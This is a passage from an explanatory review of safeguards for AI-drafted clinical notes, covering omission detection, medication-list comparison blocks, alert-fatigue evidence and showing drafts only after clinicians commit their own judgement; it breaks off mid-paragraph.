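The process takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

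A sentence such as "apixaban stopped after bleed" should score well, because clinicians usually mention such decisions. But it could still miss the top 100, which in testing contained only about half of the sentences reflected in the clinicians' summaries. The coverage check could also remove it, because the software treats a sentence as covered if it supports something in the draft and adds only a detail. If the note reads "atrial fibrillation, apixaban stopped after bleed", the model might match it to "known atrial fibrillation" in the draft and leave it off the list.

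Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked items for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one of them considered 141 of the 250 items (56.4%) clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28.4%). When a language model judged importance instead of the trained model, the figures fell to 33.2% and 6.8%. These percentages may all be somewhat high, because each item came with a machine-written explanation and the reviewers were not also shown items that the summary already covered. Lin and colleagues did not count the omissions that were missing from the lists, or test whether doctors correct more omissions when they see a list.

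Such a list can also expose other kinds of error by accident. The chart lists metoprolol 25 mg and the draft lists 50 mg, so the correct dose may appear as a missing fact. The clinic letter that disproves the penicillin allergy could appear too, but only if the software reads old letters, and OmitEHR reads the notes from the current stay.

### Marks in the chart or transcript

Software can mark facts missing from the draft in the source itself instead of copying them into a list. The doctor then sees the surrounding text, which matters if "hold apixaban" appears in a note from day four and the instruction on whether to restart it appears in a note from day six.

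*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, tested on five kinds of document. The system puts blue marks on source sentences that seem important and missing from the draft summary, and red marks on unsupported sentences in the summary. A language model rates each source sentence five times for importance and for coverage by the draft, and the software averages the ratings. A sentence gets a blue mark only if its average importance is above a threshold and its average coverage is below one.

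The developers choose the thresholds using documents in which a stronger model has already labelled the omissions. At the setting they mainly report, the method is designed to leave at most 15% of a document's omissions unmarked on average, with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds for documents like those used to set the thresholds, and it depends on what the stronger model labels as an omission.

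The marks are manageable for short sources. CARE marked about 15 of 52 sentences in transcripts of clinic visits. For one set of hospital discharge summaries, it marked 236 of 359 sentences, or about two thirds. CARE would probably mark the apixaban sentence, but the doctor would have to find it among more than 200 others.

Much of the problem comes from the labels. The stronger model had labeled 61% of the sentences in those hospital notes as important and missing, or about 219 sentences for a summary of about 36. Hospital notes repeat facts, so many of these sentences may state the same one. Grouping the repeats would shorten the doctor's search.

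### A checklist of required content

A checklist sets out what every document of a certain type must contain. For a discharge summary, it might include allergies, medicines started or stopped with the reason, pending test results, and follow-up. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that future ambient scribes could prompt for essentials that haven't been documented, such as allergies and consent.

An item for "medicines stopped during the stay" would help the doctor catch fault C even if she didn't know about the bleed. She would see that the draft doesn't list any and could check the chart. The item works less well if software fills it in, because a model that left out the apixaban once could do so again and write "none", which would wrongly reassure her.

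A fixed checklist also cannot cover every unusual fact. Suppose the daughter who normally sorts a patient's pills will be abroad for a month. This could be the most important fact for the family doctor, but it would not fall under any standard item.

Grolleau and colleagues tested checklists written for individual patients. Senior physicians chose three facts per case that a good summary must include, and ten language models voted on whether each fact was present. The researchers measured agreement with a panel of seven physicians using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. The models' agreement was 81% on one set of summaries, compared with 67% for a single physician. According to these checks, summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt contained only 48% of the key facts, and the Stanford multi-step workflow raised this to 65%.

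The physicians chose those facts from a finished discharge summary, which does not exist when a doctor reviews a new draft. Grolleau and colleagues propose that the clinician name a few critical facts herself. The doctor in the example could not name the apixaban decision because she does not know about it, but her colleague could have added it to the checklist on the day of the bleed.

### Why a general check misses omissions

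A vendor might hope to avoid all this by asking a second language model whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested such models, which they call judges, on pairs of visit notes that differed by one known error. They built the pairs in five steps:

1. A model listed the facts in a consultation transcript without seeing any note, and quoted the words behind each fact. Three further checks looked for unsupported facts, poor choices of what to include, and information that could not have come from the transcript.
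2. Models corrected a note of the consultation until it matched the transcript and contained the essential facts. This became the clean version.
3. Models located every place where the clean note stated each fact.
4. For 298 pairs, one fact was then deleted, either everywhere or only from its main position. For the other 202, a model added or altered a statement.
5. Models from two developers verified the deletions, and the researchers discarded any that failed.

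On consultations that the researchers had scripted themselves, the extraction step recovered 646 of 650 known facts. Removing facts was harder, and only 71 of 126 attempts to delete a fact completely passed. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers tested eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs. The designs varied in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each design, they calculated how often the flawed note scored worse than its clean version, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give a result of 0.5.

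The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where they would have no clean version for comparison. When the best design had to assess single notes, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an open question about missing content gives them nothing to examine. A judge can take an invented dose from the note and look for it in the transcript, but a missing allergy gives it no such starting point. The physicians in Biro's experiment, by contrast, missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

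The model and its settings also affect the scores. The main tests did not let the judges reason before answering. With a large reasoning budget, one design's score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from another developer reached 0.68 for omissions, still far below its 0.96 for added or altered content.

### Listing the facts before checking the note

To find omissions, the software lists the facts in the transcript and checks whether the note contains each one. This replaces the open question of what is missing with a yes-or-no question about each fact. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (Schumacher, Rosenthal et al., 2023) presented MED-OMIT, which used the same basic method to measure omissions.

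Fox and colleagues tried the method in two forms. The first is a pipeline that extracts about 39 facts per consultation without seeing the note. It removes weak or duplicate facts, grades the rest by importance, checks each one against the note, and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The second is a single prompt that has a model list the facts and check them in one answer. An automatic search for better prompts produced this prompt, which worked well only with a large reasoning budget.

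| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its importance |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The single prompt finds more flawed notes than the pipeline and costs about 5 cents per note instead of 45. But its output is a poor basis for a display, because a doctor who sees a score of 9 out of 10 has to reread everything. With the pipeline's output, the display can show her that the note lacks a clindamycin allergy and where the transcript mentions it.

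The separate verdicts also improve detection. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result for omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict for each fact, reached 0.79. Averaging the verdicts loses much of this benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average.

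To catch fault C, the pipeline would have to extract "apixaban stopped after a bleed" from the chart, grade it as critical and find no match in the draft. Fox and colleagues tested it only on consultations, and the extraction step would have many more chances to miss the fact in nine days of hospital notes. The pipeline was also poor at recognising added or altered content, so a support check would still be needed for the invented lung examination.

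Performance changed on notes from commercial scribes. The researchers tested both methods on 87 notes with a verified omission from their census and 174 with no verified error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. If 15.4% of notes have a verified omission, as in the census, about 30% of the notes the pipeline flags would have one. The true share may be higher, because the researchers applied a strict standard in the census and some apparent false alarms are probably real omissions. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others.

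### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods fail almost completely when the note repeats the missing fact elsewhere. This happened in 57 of the 495 test pairs. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four.

Suppose the discharge summary said "anticoagulation stopped after a bleed" near the top but had no entry about it under medication. A check for that fact would correctly report it as present, but a family doctor who goes straight to the medication list would see no blood thinner and no reason for its absence.

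Because the information is still in the note, the software can reasonably stay silent when the note is short and the next clinician will read it in full. The case for silence is weaker when the note is long. In the full benchmark of 500 pairs, a full restatement survived in 61, and in 55 of those it was under a different heading from the deleted text. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately so that the software could report a fact as misplaced, but they have not tested this.

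### Who checked the benchmark

The researchers' company, Composo, sells evaluation tools, and the pipeline they recommend is their own design. They have published the note pairs, prompts and judgements.

Sebastian Fox designed the study, wrote the paper, and carried out its physician validation. He reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. In other parts of the validation he could see the verdict he was checking, so his agreement there is weaker evidence. An independent clinician used the importance scale to grade 12 findings from the census and matched nine grades exactly. Nobody outside the author group has checked the judges' verdicts on the benchmark.

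Another concern is that the pipeline resembles the procedure that created the test, since both begin by listing facts from a transcript. A separately written fact-checking method also distinguished flawed notes from clean ones well, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on the pipeline's particular prompts. Independent clinicians would still have to confirm that the deleted facts are worth restoring.

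### Which omissions matter

A good note leaves out most of a conversation. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences, and 16.7% of those omissions were serious enough to change diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, a 200-sentence consultation would have about seven omissions, roughly one of them serious. If the software lists all seven in random order, a reader who stops after three has a 43% chance of seeing the serious one.

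Ranking omissions requires a standard of importance, and Fox and colleagues use one with three grades. An omission is critical if a competent clinician might act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. The missing apixaban decision is critical because the family doctor might restart the drug. Leaving out the exact day the patient's ankles began to swell would probably be a supporting omission.

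Without written definitions, two language models agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on how important items were, with a kappa of 0.18. With the definitions, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of items. But the definitions led the models to rate items as more important. When Fox graded ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical, he called one critical at first and six after considering more context, although he thought all ten were clinically material.

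Clinicians also disagree about which items belong in a draft. In the OmitEHR review, two clinicians agreed on 180 of 250 items (72%), but on only about half of the 141 items that at least one of them confirmed. A doctor may dismiss an item that a colleague would have added.

Other systems define importance differently, which could affect how they handle fault C. MED-OMIT weights a fact by its effect on a simulated list of possible diagnoses. The decision to stop apixaban gives little information about why the patient was breathless, so MED-OMIT might rank it low. OmitEHR relies on what clinicians included in the past, so it may repeat their habitual omissions.

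Relaxing the standard quickly produces too many alerts. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. A long list takes time to read, and a cautious doctor may add every item to the draft. The family doctor would then have to find the apixaban decision in a much longer summary.

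### Whether clinicians catch more

In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, Bedi and colleagues directly measured how often clinicians detected omissions. Clinicians found 60.3% of the omissions with CARE's marks and 50.4% without them, and reviews with the marks took no longer.

The paper's more prominent figure is a rise from 50.4% to 79.0% in "assisted" coverage, which appears to count omissions the software marked as well as those the clinicians reported. The 60.3% figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know what will reach the signed text. It should be read alongside the number of needless additions, since marks could also make clinicians more willing to add text of any kind.

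If the 79.0% includes everything the software marked, clinicians failed to report nearly a fifth of the omissions even though they were marked on the screen. The doctor in the example could likewise sign the summary without the apixaban sentence, even with it marked in blue in front of her.

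## Requiring acknowledgment of changed medications

A required acknowledgment stops the doctor from signing the summary until she has responded to each of a few named items. Medicines are an obvious choice for this because they account for many of the errors in scribe notes. The chart also stores each medicine as a separate entry with a name, dose and frequency, so software can compare them one by one.

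Hospitals already make a similar comparison by hand during medication reconciliation, when a clinician checks everything the patient takes against the new prescriptions, usually at admission and discharge. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), a paper on using language models for this task, states that over 60% of patients have a discrepancy at such transitions. An AI draft adds another list that can differ from the others.

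### Comparing the draft with the chart

The software needs six steps to get from the draft to the blocked signature:

1. It finds every drug in the draft, along with the dose, route, frequency and status (taking, stopped or on hold).
2. It maps each name to a standard code, for example in RxNorm, an American drug vocabulary. "Lexapro" and "escitalopram" then count as the same drug.
3. It retrieves the patient's medicines from the chart: what she took before admission, the current orders and the orders that ended during the stay.
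4. It compares ingredient, dose, route, frequency and status.
5. It sorts the differences. A drug is new, stopped or changed if an order accounts for the difference, and unexplained if none does.
6. It keeps the "sign" button inactive until the doctor has answered each item.

In the running example, the comparison might look like this, with an invented home dose for apixaban:

| Drug | Before admission | Orders at discharge | AI draft | Result |
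|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol | 25 mg once daily | 25 mg once daily | 50 mg once daily | Unexplained: no order for 50 mg |
| Furosemide | 40 mg once daily | 40 mg once daily | 40 mg once daily | No difference |
| Apixaban | 5 mg twice daily | Stopped | Not mentioned | Stopped, and missing from the draft |

The first row shows the wrong dose (fault A), and the last row shows the missing blood thinner, apixaban (fault C). Apixaban appears only because the software also checked the medicines from before admission. If it had compared the draft with the current orders alone, it would have found apixaban in neither and reported no difference.

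The apixaban row shows the doctor that somebody stopped the drug, but not necessarily why. The reason may be in a progress note, so the row needs a source link to the note about the bleed. The comparison does not help the doctor catch the invented lung examination (fault B). It would also miss the copied penicillin allergy (fault D), even if it covered allergies.

### Matching drug names

*Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 mentions of medicines in clinic notes at Vanderbilt University with the medication entries in the same patients' charts. Only 16.7% of the mentions had an exact match from the same visit. The share rose to 90.2% when a match could also be a drug with the same ingredient or in the same broad class, entered up to 30 days before or after the note.

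The looser rule would be dangerous in a safety check because, if any blood thinner counted as a match for any other, a draft that replaced apixaban with warfarin would pass. Under the strict rule, a block on every mismatch would mostly interrupt doctors over gaps in the software's vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues looked at annotations for 100 mentions that had no counterpart under a strict comparison of codes, and 80 of them were failures to map the name in the note. Only seven looked like medicines that appeared in the note and nowhere else.

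These figures come from ordinary clinic notes, not AI drafts, and a language model proposed the researchers' reference list of mentions. Medicines may also be easier to identify in discharge summaries, which usually list them in a standard form. Still, the software should treat "different drug" and "name not recognised" as separate results, and require a medical decision only for the first.

Doses can also be hard to compare. Two 25 mg tablets and one 50 mg tablet are the same dose, so the software has to multiply the number of tablets by their strength before comparing. Some drafts don't give a strength. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an ambient scribe wrote that a patient took "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

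It is safer to use a language model only to read the draft and leave the comparison to ordinary code. A model handles odd wording better, but in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, the models that reconciled medication data had higher precision than recall in all 20 combinations of model and data format, meaning they missed drugs more often than they invented them. A missed drug produces no row in the table and no block, so the doctor gets no sign that anything went wrong.

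### When the chart is wrong or late

The comparison shows that two records differ, but not which one is right. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure prompts in primary care, quotes a patient who noticed that a visit summary listed losartan 50 mg, which the patient had never taken. The doctor had ordered it after a misunderstanding. If an AI draft correctly left out the losartan, the software would report it as missing, and a doctor who trusted the chart could add it to the note.

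A medication change agreed aloud but not yet ordered causes the same conflict. The block is then a false alarm about the note, but it may remind the doctor to place the order. She also has to rule out that the draft recorded a plan she later dropped. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of ambient scribes, lists keeping an earlier statement after it has been corrected among the predictable faults of such drafts.

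Transcription can garble the name of the drug itself. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, report that a scribe at an Amsterdam clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". If the patient already takes nebivolol, comparing the draft with the chart will show that it is missing from the draft. If the doctor has just started it but not yet ordered it, neither the draft nor the chart contains a recognisable drug, so the software has nothing to compare.

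Plausible substitutions are harder for readers to notice but easier for software to detect. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in simulated medication histories, a scribe that also used video recorded the prostate medicine dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin. Both are real combinations with their own codes, so software would detect the swap by comparing the draft with a correct chart entry.

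Comparing the draft with the chart can miss errors when the two are not independent. Epic's scribe can read the medication list, which Meijer and de Jong count as an advantage because the model can turn a spoken "diuretic" into the documented furosemide 20 mg once daily. But if the list is out of date, the old dose goes into the draft and matches the chart. The scribe can also suggest orders after the consultation. If a misheard dose enters both the note and the order, and the doctor accepts the order first, the note will match the chart. The software should therefore compare the draft with the chart as it stood before the visit, and label any order that came from the same recording.

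### Ticking, clicking, choosing and retyping

The designer has to decide how users must respond when the software finds a difference. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, distinguishes soft stops, which usually require only an acknowledgment, from hard stops, which let the user continue only after a significant step such as calling a pharmacist. Most designs for AI drafts would fall between the two, and the effort they require can vary.

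| Form of response | What the doctor does about metoprolol | What happens if she does not read |
|---|---|---|
| One "reviewed" box | Ticks once for all medicines | 50 mg stays in the summary |
| A click per item | Clicks "confirm" beside metoprolol | 50 mg stays in the summary |
| Choice of two values | Selects 25 mg or 50 mg, with neither preselected | She is right about half the time, by luck |
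| Retyping | Types the dose into an empty field | She may copy 50 mg from the draft |

A doctor can tick a box without reading the list because the tick is the same whether the list is right or wrong. Ticking is also the quickest way to reach the signature, and after 50 correct lists it has become a habit. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes a similar yes-or-no prompt that asked some prescribers whether they were complying with the state law limiting opioid prescriptions. They could answer "yes" without knowing what was in the prescription.

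Requiring one click per item at least makes the doctor move her pointer to the metoprolol row, but she makes the same click whether the dose is right or wrong. If she must choose between two values, she has to notice that they differ. Retyping the dose requires her to have a number in mind, though she may copy it from the draft if it is still visible. A stricter version would hide the draft's dose, which comes close to asking for her plan before showing her the draft.

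The more demanding forms can also introduce errors. Suppose the draft and the chart give different doses in 100 blocks, the draft is wrong in 60 and the chart in 40, and doctors answer 20 without reading. With a "confirm" button, those 20 answers change nothing. With a choice of two values in random order, they correct about six wrong doses and replace about four right ones with wrong ones. If the chart value always came first and hurried doctors always picked it, they would correct 12 doses and introduce eight errors. A "not sure" button would give doctors an alternative to guessing.

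### Evidence from order entry

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that tests required acknowledgment on AI drafts. Research on using AI to compare medication lists is also at an early stage. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 studies published up to June 2024. All of them dealt with compiling the patient's medication list, two also identified discrepancies between lists, and none helped to resolve them. Only one was a usability study. The review excluded purely rule-based tools, some of which already detect discrepancies.

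The closest evidence comes from order entry, the part of the record where clinicians prescribe drugs and request tests. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions, of two ways to make clinicians check that they had the right patient's record open. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to continue. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened. A control group ordered as usual.

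The researchers counted a likely error when a clinician withdrew an order within ten minutes and then placed it for a different patient within the next ten. In an earlier phase of the study, 170 of 223 such events (76%) were confirmed as wrong-patient orders. The click reduced the odds of an event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals do not overlap, so the extra effort of retyping probably reduced errors further.

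This measure misses wrong orders that clinicians never noticed. It is still a reasonable way to compare the groups if the checks did not change how often clinicians later noticed their own mistakes.

Retyping took 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. When errors are rare, these seconds add up to a lot of time for each error prevented. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study from five New York emergency departments, where doctors had to confirm the patient's identity after a forced delay of 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, but doctors spent 1.5 hours for each error averted.

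### A hard stop that worked too well

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a much stronger block at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to an alert that blocked the order for the second drug, or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician. Clinicians could override the alert by calling the pharmacy or by entering on the screen that they needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

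The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times an alert would have appeared in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

At first, the hospital's ethics board questioned whether it was fair to withhold the alert from the control group. After six months, the board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One received the antibiotic three days late, a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment, and two others went without warfarin for one and three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed. But the alerts in the intervention group concerned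 only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected.

The main outcome could not have revealed this problem, because it counted not reordering the drug within ten minutes as a success, even when a clinician had given up on an antibiotic that the patient needed. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert did more harm than good, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

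### How often clinicians override alerts

Most alerts are weaker than this one, and clinicians dismiss most of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that reviews 44 studies, estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

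A high override rate does not prove that clinicians have stopped reading. In the study of blood-pressure prompts, clinicians overrode more than half, and the most common reasons they gave were plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Those are sensible responses to a suggestion to prescribe. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too widely to show whether overrides are usually inappropriate.

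*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue, and that review used the number of alerts. The paper recommends looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The decline after three months in the Pennsylvania trial resembles such a fall, although some of the later reorders may have been justified.

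### From orders to drafts

In Adelman's trial, typing information worked better than clicking, and of the trial's results this seems most likely to hold for AI drafts. However, the clinicians already knew which patient they meant to treat, and typing the initials only made them recall it. The doctor in the running example has known her patient for two days and may not know what the metoprolol dose should be. An empty field would help her only if it led her to check the medication chart.

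The override rates for interaction alerts apply less well to dose differences. An interaction alert warns about a risk the clinician has often already considered, whereas a difference in dose means that at least one of two records is wrong or out of date, so doctors should have less reason to dismiss it. They would have more reason to dismiss the differences if most turned out to be unrecognised drug names.

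A blocked signature also delays the note rather than the medication, so the danger is probably smaller than the delays in Pennsylvania suggest. But if a product also prepares orders, and one signature releases both the orders and the note, a dispute about metoprolol could delay an unrelated antibiotic. Vendors can avoid this by blocking only the disputed line.

A planted-error study could settle some of these questions by giving one group of clinicians a "confirm" button and another a choice between the draft's value and the chart's. Where the two doses differ, the draft should sometimes be correct and the chart wrong. Otherwise, clinicians who always chose the chart would get a perfect score, and the study could not detect whether they would replace correct doses with wrong ones.

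### Which medicines merit a block

Guo and colleagues recommend that clinicians learn a fixed routine for checking the riskiest details in a draft, including all drug names and doses. A designer could build that routine into the software and block until the clinician acknowledges every difference. Nobody would then have to predict which drug will matter. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues suggest concentrating on high-alert medicines, those most likely to cause serious harm when errors occur, and name drugs against blood clots as a candidate. They were writing about data entry for AI reconciliation tools, but the same reasoning applies to blocks. Clinicians have limited patience, so designers should interrupt them where mistakes are most dangerous.

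The case for requiring acknowledgment is strongest for anticoagulants such as apixaban. Too high a dose can cause bleeding and too low a dose can cause a stroke. Hospital teams also often pause these drugs, so the medication list at discharge may well differ from the one at admission. Insulin is just as dangerous, but its dose can change daily during a hospital stay. Comparing against every insulin order would produce many differences, most of them irrelevant by the time the patient goes home, so the software should check only the discharge regimen.

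Some doctors already encounter a hard stop when they prescribe opioids. A second stop on the summary would repeat the first, unless it appeared only when the draft and the prescription differed.

Allergies are the most contentious case. A lost allergy can be fatal, and in the simulated medication histories a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". But allergy lists also contain old mistakes, and a block that favoured the list would preserve them. It makes sense to block when the draft omits a listed allergy, and to let the doctor mark an entry as disputed when the draft contradicts it.

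The decision to use a block should not depend on harm alone, because an unnecessary block wastes time. A hospital could first run the comparison silently and have pharmacists check a sample of the differences. The following example uses invented numbers for 10,000 discharge summaries. In it, each response takes five seconds, and a block raises the share of errors corrected by 30 percentage points compared with showing the same difference without a block.

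| Medicine | Differences found | Errors in the draft | Serious errors | Extra serious errors corrected | Time per serious error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulants | 400 | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2 minutes |
| Insulin | 1,200 | 120 | 40 | 12 | 8 minutes |
| Paracetamol | 3,000 | 150 | 3 | 0.9 | 4.6 hours |

In this example, paracetamol has the most errors but the weakest case for a block. Insulin takes four times as much time as anticoagulants, mainly because only a tenth of its differences are errors in the draft. If the software removed half of the false differences, the time would fall to about five minutes. The hospital should repeat the count after a few months because the 30 points may shrink as doctors get used to the block.

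Differences that don't merit a block can still appear in the comparison table. Some evidence suggests that a well-placed display can reduce errors without interrupting clinicians. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a non-randomised study of more than 2.5 million orders, clinicians placed fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record displayed the patient's photograph. However, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of prescribing alerts, notes that only alerts that interrupt the clinician have support from randomised trials.

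Even a well-chosen block needs an option for doctors who can't yet settle the question. The doctor in the running example may reach the apixaban row late on a Friday, when the colleague who stopped the drug has gone home and the note about the bleed has no restart plan. If her only options are "continue" and "stopped for good", she has to guess or leave the summary unsigned. A third option could let her send it with the line "apixaban stopped after a bleed, restart not yet decided", and the family doctor would know to ask before prescribing it again.

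## Showing the AI draft in stages

With staged reveal, the software shows the doctor the draft later or in parts, usually after she has recorded her own judgement. For example, if she has to note the medication changes before she reads the summary, she has her own answer to compare with it. Links, flags, omission lists and blocking steps, by contrast, are all designed for a doctor who is already looking at the draft.

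### Four forms

The mildest form of staging lets the clinician choose between starting from the draft and starting from a blank page. In some products the draft is already on the screen when she chooses, so her choice affects how much she types but not what she reads first. A stricter version hides the draft until she asks for it.

A delay hides the draft for a set time, such as 30 seconds, while the clinician reads the patient's message or the chart. She may start to form her own answer or turn to another task, and the software can't detect which. If she answers 20 messages a day, a 30-second delay adds up to ten minutes a day.

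Showing the draft one section at a time is meant to spread the doctor's attention more evenly. A doctor who would skim the sixth line of a long summary may read it properly when it has a screen to itself. But some errors can be found only by comparing two sections. The discharge summary in the running example mentions atrial fibrillation in its first sentence but lists no blood thinner under medication. A careful doctor could notice the mismatch, but she has to remember the first sentence if it is gone when she reaches the medication list, so earlier sections should stay on the screen.

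The most demanding form is commitment first:

1. The software generates the draft and keeps it hidden.
2. The clinician fills in a few short fields, such as diagnosis, medication changes and follow-up.
3. The software saves her entries, finds the matching content in the draft and compares the two.
4. It shows the draft and marks each difference.
5. The clinician checks each difference against the source record and corrects the draft or her own entry.

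### Anchoring and defending a first answer

People who see a suggested answer before they have thought about a question tend to stay close to that answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who first reads the AI's medication list may check only whether it looks plausible. Asking her to list the medication changes before she sees the draft makes her recall them or look them up.

There is also reason to expect the opposite result. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, don't want to waste the effort they put into it, and look for evidence that they were right. In one of the cited studies, people who reversed a decision regretted it more afterwards, even though the outcome had improved. A doctor who has committed to a wrong answer might therefore defend it against a correct draft.

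Asking doctors to commit to their own assessment before they see the AI draft should thus protect against errors in the draft, but it may preserve the doctors' own errors. Which effect matters more depends on how often the doctor and the draft are each wrong, and on whether the doctor checks the chart when the two disagree.

### The running example with commitment first

Suppose the doctor fills in three fields before she sees the AI-drafted discharge summary. To fill in the medication field, she opens the list of past orders and learns that the ward team had stopped apixaban. She also enters a blood test that she arranged with the patient that morning but had not yet recorded.

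| Field | Doctor's entry | AI draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Worsening heart failure, atrial fibrillation | The same | Agreement |
| Medication changes | Apixaban stopped | No mention | Missing from the draft |
| Follow-up | Heart failure clinic in two weeks, blood test in one week | Clinic only | Blood test missing from the draft |

The apixaban mismatch reveals fault C. The chart does not contain the blood test, so its absence from the draft is not strictly an omission, and the doctor could not have discovered it by comparing the draft with the chart. Having the doctor commit before seeing the draft can therefore add information that only the doctor has.

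This result depends on the doctor looking up the orders. If she fills in the field from memory, she may assume that a patient with atrial fibrillation still takes a blood thinner and enter "apixaban continued". The software will find a mismatch, but her entry is more dangerous than the draft. If she stands by it, she will add apixaban to the summary, and the family doctor will continue a drug that caused a bleed. Showing the stop order next to the mismatch would make this less likely. If she instead enters "none", her entry will match a draft that mentions no changes, and the match may reassure her.

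The comparison misses the invented lung examination (fault B) because no field covers it. A field for examination findings would help, but each further type of statement would need its own field, and the doctor would soon be writing the whole summary. The comparison also misses the wrong metoprolol dose (fault A), because the patient's dose did not change during the stay and the doctor has no reason to enter it under medication changes. If there were an allergy field, the doctor would probably copy the penicillin allergy mistake (fault D) into it from the allergy list.

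### Experiments with the order of advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to make people think before they accept AI advice. They analysed results from 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

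Some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw it at once picked the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing designs and 49% among people who had no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

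Across all meals, including those with correct advice, forcing made no significant difference to performance. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer commitment over a simple delay.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. They base this mainly on correlations showing that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. In the direct comparison, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but wanted to use the system often only slightly less (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale), a difference that chance could explain.

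Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

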